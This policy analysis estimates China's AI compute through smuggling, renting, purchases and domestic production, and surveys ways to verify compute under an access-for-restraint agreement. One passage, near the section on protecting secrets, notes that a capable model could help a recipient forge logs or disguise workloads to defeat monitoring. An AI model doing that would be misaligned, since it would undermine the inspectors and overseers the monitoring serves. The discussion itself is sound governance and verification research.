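Chip smuggling usually starts with a sale that looks lawful. A server company sells machines to a buyer in a country where they are allowed, such as Malaysia. The buyer may be a shell company, or a real cloud business that orders more than it installs. Brokers then take the servers to China, sometimes through another country. The chips are easy to sell there because Chinese law doesn't forbid trade in chips that the United States has restricted. Researchers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for such chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though the researchers considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

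The largest prosecution so far follows this pattern. The US Department of Justice has indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and arrested an executive. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), prosecutors allege that the employees steered $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that could not have stored or used so many servers. Brokers working with the defendants allegedly sent most of them to China. The indictment explicitly identifies only $510 million worth of servers that arrived there, in April and May 2025, and prosecutors had not proved the case when Epoch AI published its study. A much smaller case, against Hao Global, ended in a plea deal over 1,776 H100s that probably reached China.

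The chips in all the public smuggling allegations total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of that. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the rest went, and Epoch AI's range for the number smuggled in this case starts at zero.

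Epoch AI estimated total smuggling from known cases by guessing what share of smuggling is discovered. It assumed between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. A second method, which multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring, since both depend on a guess about what investigators and journalists missed.

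Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024, with a median of 140,000. ChinaTalk built on that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Its median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, after the Supermicro indictment became public. Because one case can change an estimate this much, a provider should not treat any of these medians as a measurement.

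Smuggled compute roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's median estimates. The number of smuggled chips rose much less, from 169,000 to 280,000. Most of the growth in compute came from smugglers switching to newer, more powerful chips. If customs intercepted the same share of shipments each year, more compute would therefore still get through. Another, temporary cause was that the US government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025, and some of the buyers turned to smugglers. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow since then.

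Public records show only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The chips were hidden inside larger contracts with little-known suppliers. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together, these purchases and shipments are worth less than 1% of the value of the hardware in the Supermicro case.

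Trade statistics give a broader but less certain view. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although the two countries may also count goods in transit differently. The servers appear in China's figures because importers had little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. If an agreement made access to a model depend on the recipient's compute, the recipient's government would have a reason to keep such imports out of its published figures.

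Counting smuggled chips also overstates how useful they are. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one. This matters more for a giant training run than for research, because a developer can run experiments on a few hundred smuggled chips in an ordinary data centre.

### Renting

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips that they were not allowed to import. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had concluded in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export. Data centres could therefore serve customers in places where shipping the hardware would have required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing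 Capabilities* (2026).

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even for data centres in other countries. Many in the industry became unsure whether this requirement still applied after May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to clear up the confusion. The licence requirement still applied, but the guidance (BIS, 2026) also let genuine data centre operators continue activities that complied with the rules, so Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad.

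ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organisations had remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). That makes renting the largest of the four routes and the most uncertain. The estimate adds up known projects, such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, then applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would answer.

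ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending signals over long distances. A reader commenting on the article replies that the delay should not be much of a barrier and that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad probably matter more. The objection is convincing, because the heavy data traffic in a training run is between chips in the same building, and the developer's staff only need to send instructions and receive results.

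US officials also believe that a Chinese developer has trained models this way. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Kimi K3 had attracted attention because it came close to the leading American systems even though Moonshot had comparatively little compute (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). If Kratsios is right, Moonshot had more compute than it appeared to, so Kimi K3 is weaker evidence of what a developer can do with few chips.

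#### The American rule of November 2026

In November 2026, BIS announced new restrictions that it says are meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip exports by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on publication on 19 November. News reports give several dates because BIS released the text before it took effect. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

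The main provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" compute to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The provision also covers chips exported for another purpose if the data centre later uses them to serve such customers.

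Compute counts as significant above 12 million total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or about 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work and data as one system.

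Data centres that already provided this much compute to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the 90 days as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but Morrison Foerster reads the provision as covering only existing data centre services. Some shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance.

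The second provision concerns smuggling more than renting. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Shipments for companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the reports are monthly, and countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

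A Chinese company could stay below the threshold at every site by renting 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres. It could not easily combine them for one large training run, but it could run a separate experiment in each. At the 40% of rated speed assumed earlier, 700 H100s perform about 7 × 10^23 operations a month, not far from the largest run of the recipient in the earlier example. The threshold therefore restrains big training runs much more than the experiments on which the chip argument mainly depends. BIS might treat deliberate splitting as evasion, but it would first have to discover that the same customer was behind all the contracts. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites among the main points on which industry should comment.

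Another weakness of the rule is that it requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, and some owners are hard to identify. C4ADS examined Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and could say only that its network of owners "may have ties" to China. Before the rule appeared, ChinaTalk argued that the US government could not enforce its policies without a general requirement for cloud companies to identify their customers.

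The rule also exempts compute for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs some of the world's largest, and its Johor cluster is the biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate. The exemption works only if someone checks that the exempt chips are not running AI experiments.

The penalty for existing data centres that fail to get a licence is that they may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that wants Nvidia's next chips, but less so to one that already has all the hardware it needs. It is also hard to say how much compute the rule will remove, because BIS did not quantify the remote computing at issue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

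#### What Moonshot expects

The best public indication of the rule's possible effect comes from Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

A company's expectation is weaker evidence than an observed delay, and a company lobbying against a rule has some reason to exaggerate its effects. If the figure is roughly right, though, it suggests that Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips. If its pace of releases were proportional to its compute, a doubling of the interval between releases would mean that half of its compute is overseas. Under Greenblatt's exponents, halving its pace would require losing almost four-fifths of its compute.

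The forecast also suggests that cutting off rented compute can slow a developer within months. Stopping new shipments takes longer to have an effect because the developer keeps the chips it already has.

### Buying

Compute can also stop being scarce without anyone breaking a rule. The United States has repeatedly changed its limits on chip sales to China since 2022, and at each stage Nvidia could lawfully sell some chips there. ChinaTalk has used data from Epoch AI to estimate how much compute China acquired this way.

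| Period | Main chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | Nvidia A100 | 63,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Nvidia A800 and H800 | 155,000 |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | Nvidia H20, AMD MI308X | 245,000 |

The first restrictions depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia slowed the connections between chips and sold the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the originals. When Washington tightened the limits on arithmetic a year later, Nvidia designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200 but high memory bandwidth. China bought about 1.5 million H20s. They add relatively little to a count of H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. A recipient that held the provider's weights could run the model on H20s and keep its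 stronger chips for experiments.

A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) made much larger sales possible. Before then, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Now it considers each application on its merits if the chip's TPP is below 21,000. The H200 qualifies because its arithmetic speed is the same as the H100's, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful. The exporter must also show that the sales will not cause shortages for American customers, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The presumption of refusal still applies to data centres that Chinese companies run in other countries.

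The rule also limits shipments of each product to China to half of what the manufacturer ships to customers in the United States. For every million H200s it ships to American customers, Nvidia could still send 500,000 to China, which would provide more compute than China bought lawfully from 2020 to April 2025. ChinaTalk left H200s out of its count because in April 2026 the orders were still unconfirmed and seemed to be stalled in the regulatory process.

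Lawful sales are the most visible of the four routes. The manufacturers are public companies that report their revenue, and the government that issues the licences can count the chips, so ChinaTalk gives its narrowest range for this route, from 395,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents. The provider may not control these sales. A company that shares its models has no say over its government's export policy, and the officials who negotiate an access-for-restraint agreement may not be the ones who approve chip sales. The policy can also change within months. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but China also restricted H20 imports.

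That last step shows that a recipient may turn down chips it is allowed to buy. A government that wants to grow its own chip industry has a reason to limit foreign competition, even if its AI companies are short of compute. A provider can't rely on such refusals, because the government can reverse them whenever its priorities change.

### Making

China is the only plausible recipient that can make large numbers of AI chips itself without American designs. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese manufacturers had supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents (range 560,000 to 1.1 million). Huawei made more than three-quarters of them. Alibaba's chip division was second, with about 70,500.

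Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. These chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, so Huawei alone could nearly double China's stock of domestic compute in one year. Huawei's output would still be less than 4% of Nvidia's, which is about 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year.

#### Why memory limits production

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with memory that supplies it with data. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies connected by thousands of tiny wires. China can make plenty of logic dies but little HBM.

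The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all this capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of logic dies a year. This figure is compatible with Epoch AI's much lower forecast, because a logic die needs suitable memory to become a finished AI chip.

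Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's production in 2026 shows how the company gets around the shortage. About 750,000 of the chips use slower memory that Chinese companies can already make in large numbers. These chips suit the first stage of answering a request, when a model reads the prompt, better than the later stage, when it writes the answer. Another 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers supplied in 2025, and 80,000 use more recently smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. About a third of the chips that China appears to make for itself therefore depend on foreign memory.

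The stockpile will probably run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output by then. Huawei's output in 2028 would rise to about 11 million if it obtained ten times as much HBM from smugglers as from Chinese factories, though Epoch AI considers this implausible. So a provider that wanted to limit Chinese production would do better to look for smuggled memory than to count logic dies.

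Growth after 2028 could be much faster. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in a year in an optimistic scenario where 18 times as much HBM is produced in 2030 as in 2026. Nvidia would still be far ahead, with nearly 100 million in 2028. But an agreement signed today might well still be in force when Huawei reached that level.

#### Weaker chips and worse software

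Each Huawei chip is also much weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip in 2026, does arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. US controls on chipmaking machines prevent SMIC from matching the transistor density of chips from Taiwan's best factories, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Nvidia links 72 chips in its fastest standard network, while Huawei plans systems with 8,192. Huawei cannot give every pair of chips in such a system a full-speed connection, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work close together. That software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back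 to Nvidia hardware. Counts of H100-equivalents therefore probably overstate what Chinese chips can currently do in practice, though the software should gradually improve as Chinese developers use it more.

Huawei is very unlikely to match Nvidia's output this decade, but China could reach a fixed level of capability without matching it. On paper, the chips Huawei produces in 2026 could carry out more than 25 simultaneous three-month training runs of 10^26 operations each. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less compute than one such run. Even if the real figure is only a quarter as high, the chips could carry out six of these runs at once.

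Chip production is easier to observe than smuggling, because factories are large and many of the companies publish accounts. Several smaller Chinese chip designers plan to sell shares to the public, which would require them to disclose more. But once production is running, the provider has little control over it, because there is no licence to withdraw.

### Comparing the routes

The next table uses ChinaTalk's estimates for all four routes, so that the figures come from one method. Epoch AI's higher estimate for smuggling is in brackets. The judgements in the last two columns are rougher.

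| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Visibility | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Low for outsiders, high for the cloud company | Weeks, if a data centre has spare chips |
| Making | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Fairly high | Years for new factories |
| Buying | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | High | Months after a change of policy |
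| Smuggling | 452,000 (660,000) | 194,000 to 1.3 million (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Low | Months, but in smaller batches |

The total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents has a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino reaches the same total by estimating how many chips Chinese companies need to train and run their models. The match gives only limited support to the total because it depends on an assumed rate of use. Corvino calculates that the companies need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that only 20% of the whole fleet is in use at any time, a figure based partly on conversations. At 40%, the total would be 1.4 million.

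A reader of ChinaTalk's first article points to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official counted operations at the precision common in training, this would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, at one petaflop per H100. That is surprisingly close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

A recipient can rent chips within weeks, but the provider's government can also cut off access to them, as the November rule is meant to do. Chips that a recipient has bought, smuggled or made stay with it for years. A provider might therefore prefer a recipient that rents from a cloud company willing to monitor it, as Dennis and colleagues suggested for shared compute, to one that responds to a ban by building up its own stock.

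If smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025 and Huawei produced as much as expected in 2026, those two sources would add about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in a year, half of ChinaTalk's total. World compute is growing faster, at 3.3-fold a year, so China's share would shrink if nothing else changed. But its experiment compute could still grow considerably over an agreement lasting several years, even if American export policy stayed the same.

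The routes also affect one another. When the US government banned the H20, some demand moved to smuggled chips, and a successful ban on renting would probably do the same. Huawei's chip production depends partly on smuggled memory. A provider that closes one route should expect the others to grow, so it cannot estimate the effect of a ban by subtracting that route from the total.

Hardly any recipient smaller than China could make its own AI chips in quantity, which is the slowest and most permanent way to add compute. But most countries are not under a US arms embargo and can buy or rent advanced chips much more freely than China can. They are usually limited by money, electricity and their place in the manufacturer's queue. A rich state with few chips today could openly acquire many within a year or two, unless its access-for-restraint agreement also limited its purchases. Malaysia, Singapore,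 Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil would now need licences for such purchases, which gives the United States a way to enforce a limit.

Small quantities also matter more to a small recipient. The 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case amount to less than 0.1% of China's compute, but they would almost triple the compute of a recipient with a thousand H100s. Such a recipient could rent another thousand from a single data centre without standing out among the cloud company's other clients. A start-up in the United States could do this without crossing a border, so export controls would not apply. The model provider would have to write limits on compute into the contract and get the right to inspect the recipient's cloud accounts.

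## Measuring how much compute a recipient has

An inspector who counted every AI chip in a country would still not know how much compute its researchers have. Some of the chips may be serving customers or sitting idle, and the researchers may be renting others abroad. What the provider needs to know is the recipient's experiment compute:

experiment compute = (chips owned + chips rented from others − chips rented out) × share in use × share of that used for experiments

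Chips the recipient makes itself are part of what it owns, but they have to be counted separately because they never pass through customs or appear in a foreign company's accounts.

Suppose a recipient owns 60,000 H100-equivalents and rents another 40,000 abroad. At any time, 90% of them are running, and 30% of that compute goes to experiments. Its experiment compute is 27,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector who missed the rented chips but got everything else right would report 16,200. If the recipient raised the experiment share to 60%, its experiment compute would double without any new chips.

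### Sales records and chip registers

Sales records are available now. Chip makers publish their revenue, customs offices record shipments, and outside analysts combine the two. Epoch AI has public trackers of chip sales and chip owners. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a third, newer tracker, which estimates how much compute five leading developers use. The estimates include rented chips (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI, 2026).

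Estimates of compute are rough even for well-known companies. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The top of that range is 50% higher than the bottom. A state's compute would be even harder to estimate if the state wanted to hide it.

A sales record also shows only the first buyer. To follow a chip after that, inspectors would need a register. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, sketches how one could work. Every advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier, and states would tell an international organisation where each chip is and what it can do. They would report chip-making machines in the same way. Data-centre-grade chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage, facilities that destroy them, or transit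 with a time limit. No such international register exists yet.

With a register, inspectors could check a random sample of the listed chips instead of every one. If 5% of the chips listed at a site were missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, however large the site. If 1% were missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. They would have found Megaspeed's unexplained gap of some 50,000 chips almost immediately.

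But sampling works only for chips on the register. Millions of chips were sold before any register began, and chips from a factory that never reports its output would also be missing. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would therefore put monitors in chip factories. If that proved infeasible, the notes to *Article VI* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website suggest banning the production of new AI chips, which would be simpler to check but would also end their harmless uses.

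### Location checks built into chips

A chip can also help show where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key from the factory and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres from the server. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays. But if a chip registered in Johor kept replying slowly to a server in Singapore, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

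This method could catch smuggling of new chips. It can't find chips that lack the feature or that their owner has disconnected, and anyone who extracts the secret key can fake the answers from somewhere else. It also doesn't detect renting, since a chip in Malaysia passes the check even if a Chinese company is using all of its compute.

The necessary security features partly exist. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with Confidential Computing, a set of features that includes protected keys and control over which system software a chip will run. They expect current versions to be hackable. Chips made in China pose a further problem, because the provider would be relying on security features that the recipient's own industry designed.

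### Satellites and electricity

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares ten methods and groups them by how much cooperation they need. It calls those that need little or none "national technical means", a term from nuclear arms control. The standard example is satellite images, which are already available and can show a large data centre under construction, its cooling equipment and its connection to the grid.

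An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and is very hard to hide. A cluster of 1,000 needs 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could use without attracting attention. An analyst also can't tell from power data which chips are inside, and a megawatt of new chips does considerably more computation than a megawatt of old ones.

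Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, which seems right for this purpose. Satellites can find the sites where a recipient might do a giant training run, but many experiments need only a few hundred chips, which satellites may not detect.

### Inspections under the MIRI draft treaty

The most detailed plan for inspections is in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft would halt nearly all frontier AI development, so it is much stricter than a typical access-for-restraint agreement would be. The exchange is similar, though, because MIRI expects members to get access to supervised chips and safe AI applications in return.

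Within 120 days, each country would have to locate every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, inventory the chips and move them into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Inspectors would compare the chips with the inventory and the paperwork, and would accompany national officials when chips were moved. The draft suggests that every cluster be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. Given credible evidence of a violation, inspectors could demand a visit within 24 hours. MIRI would add interviews with researchers, auditors inside selected organisations, and protection and asylum for whistleblowers.

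According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), training runs above 10^22 operations would need monitoring and those above 10^24 would be illegal. The limit on cluster size fits these thresholds well. Sixteen H100s at 40% of their rated speed would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24, so someone who stayed just below the limit could do small experiments but not a prohibited training run.

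A limit that low is hard to enforce, because sixteen H100s fit in two servers. The notes to *Article V* acknowledge that verification is likely to be straightforward only for large data centres, which intelligence agencies probably know about already. For smaller ones, the international body would try to build confidence by overseeing each country's own efforts to collect its chips. A government that was hiding small clusters could easily evade this oversight.

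Inspectors know how to count equipment and check serial numbers, so on-site inspection needs no new technology, only an agreement that lets them in. But inspectors in the recipient's territory can't see the compute it rents elsewhere. To measure that, the provider needs the cloud companies' customer records or the cooperation of every country that hosts large data centres.

### Checking what the chips are running

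Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips do. Baker and colleagues divide this task into four checks: that the declared work happened, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade, so excellent monitoring of declared sites does little good if hidden ones are easy to build.

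They describe six ways to do the checking, three technical and three based on people:

- Security features in the chips could log each program that runs and sign the log. This would give inspectors the most complete picture, but only if the chips are secure against their own owner.
- Network taps could copy the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Technicians could fit some versions to existing clusters.
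- Power meters and similar sensors could measure how hard the chips are working. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on chips they trust, estimate how much compute all of it should have taken, and see whether the total matches the readings.
- Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work could reveal violations of any kind. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

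The three methods based on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic, finding that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements but that others would need major investment in data centre equipment.

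For an agreement that relies on scarce experiment compute, the biggest weakness of all these methods is that they may miss small violations. Baker and colleagues designed their framework for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and they warn that inspectors may be unable to tell smaller violations from statistical noise. If the sensors at a site with 100,000 chips were accurate to 5%, the recipient could hide the work of 5,000 chips there, enough to run ten 500-chip experiments at once.

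Distinguishing training from inference is also not enough to show whether a job is research. A model's attempts during reinforcement learning are inference by any physical measure, and so is the work of an AI agent that writes research code. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only totals, such as the ratio of training to inference, will not be sufficient. A person or an automated system has to look at the code, the data and what happens to the results.

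### The research share, and what Anthropic has published

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". The figures cover the week of 13 to 20 July, when safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development.

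Sources disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, AI-driven research used about 12% of the research compute. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박, 2026), interprets the 12% as the share of AI-led research that went to safety. A negotiator who confused the two would misjudge how much research Anthropic had handed over to AI. The Korean summary adds that outside checks would require Anthropic to publish its definitions with its numbers and let someone rerun its classification on a random sample of jobs.

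The figures, as EconoTimes describes them, show how Anthropic divided its research compute but not how much it had. A company with 100,000 chips that uses 6% of its research compute for safety could be using 28,200 chips for other research if research takes 30% of its total compute, or 56,400 if it takes 60%. Auditors of an access-for-restraint agreement would need to know research's share of the total at all times, because a company that knew which week they would check could run its biggest experiments in another.

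Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a fuller version for AI companies that agree to slow down. A company would log every job with its owner, type of chip, running time, code and data. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they improve the company's models, and estimate how much compute was idle. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the result, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it says do not improve its models. An outside auditor would check the result.

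In one example, a company racing ahead spends 64% of its compute on research that makes its models more capable, including training runs. After it agrees to slow down, it spends about 20% on this research. An inspector counting chips would not see the change.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a company that wanted to cheat. Two of their main worries are that the company could use compute outside the audited system and that it could label research as something else. They argue that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. Nobody has tested this, and they say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. The proposal also assumes that the company lets auditors into its systems, and a foreign government may refuse to do so.

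Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors must verify a company's stock of chips as well as their allocation, because the company can do forbidden work on chips the auditors don't know about. Lifland also warns that a company could use another company's public models for its AI research. Under hosted access, the recipient openly uses the provider's model for its research. Because the provider runs the model, it can measure this use with its own logs and needs outside help only to measure the recipient's experiments.

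### Protecting secrets during inspections

A recipient could object that inspections would reveal the location of sites an enemy might bomb, and that checks on what its chips are running would expose its code, data and model weights to a competitor. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that companies worry about exposing sensitive information even when they have agreed to an outside review. METR kept only the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. A government would presumably be warier of foreign inspectors.

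The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for sharing locations by telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The 1991 START I treaty included a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams. Baker and colleagues cite this experience and add that states could protect data centres through deterrence and physical shielding. They consider data centre locations much less sensitive than records of what the chips do, because an opponent can't use the locations to build a better model.

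The main proposal for protecting code and weights is to have machines do the checking. The recipient puts its encrypted records into a computer that both sides have examined. The computer runs a test that they have agreed on and releases only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this for safety tests, with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes devoting a whole data centre, which both sides would verify, to such tests.

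Each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the computer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design meant to avoid this problem, in which neither side has to trust any digital part. Several machines repeat the same calculation and compare results, and both sides can inspect the simple analogue parts. The system then discloses its results in a format fixed in advance. If the design works, it would resolve most of the objection about secrets, but it is still a proposal.

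A system that made 10,000 checks a year with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would still wrongly flag an honest recipient about ten times a year. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which describes the same design, warns that an agreement would collapse if the inspecting side treated every fault as a violation, but that a cheater could pass off real violations as faults. It recommends testing the system to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on how to investigate alarms so that each investigation clearly establishes whether the cause was error or malice.

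A capable model could also help a recipient defeat the monitoring. MIRI's Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that mechanisms that hold up against highly capable AI may be very difficult to build. In an access-for-restraint agreement, the provider would be supplying that AI. The provider could look for requests to forge logs or disguise a workload if it hosted the model, but not if it had handed over the weights.

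### What an error costs at one date

Suppose the recipient's true experiment compute is 30% above the measured figure, so inspectors missed 23% of the total. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function with a compute weight of 0.45, research runs about 12.5% faster than the provider thinks (1.3^0.45 ≈ 1.125), and the recipient does a year's expected research in under eleven months. If compute is the only bottleneck, research runs 30% faster, and the year's work takes a little over nine months.

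How much the error matters also depends on how short of compute the recipient is. The table shows how much faster research goes than the provider calculated, with the same weights as before.

| Situation | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-equipped company without the model | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| The same company with a tenfold labour speed-up | 26% | 12% | 6% |
| Recipient with a tenth of the chips per researcher and a tenfold labour speed-up | 30% | 12% | 2% |

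If labour and compute are complements, measurement errors matter more once the recipient has access to the model, because the extra labour makes its research even more dependent on chips. So the provider needs the most accurate measurements in the case where scarce chips protect it best. If labour and compute are substitutes, the extra labour can replace chips, so neither the errors nor the chip shortage matters much.

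Errors in the stock of chips and in the research share multiply, so if both true figures are 14% above the measured ones, experiment compute is 30% higher than the provider believes. Dean and Larsen's 6% could also lead to a 30% error if it means six percentage points of all compute, because a recipient that reports using 20% for research might really be using 26%. If it means 6% of the reported figure, research would be less than 3% faster under Cobb-Douglas.

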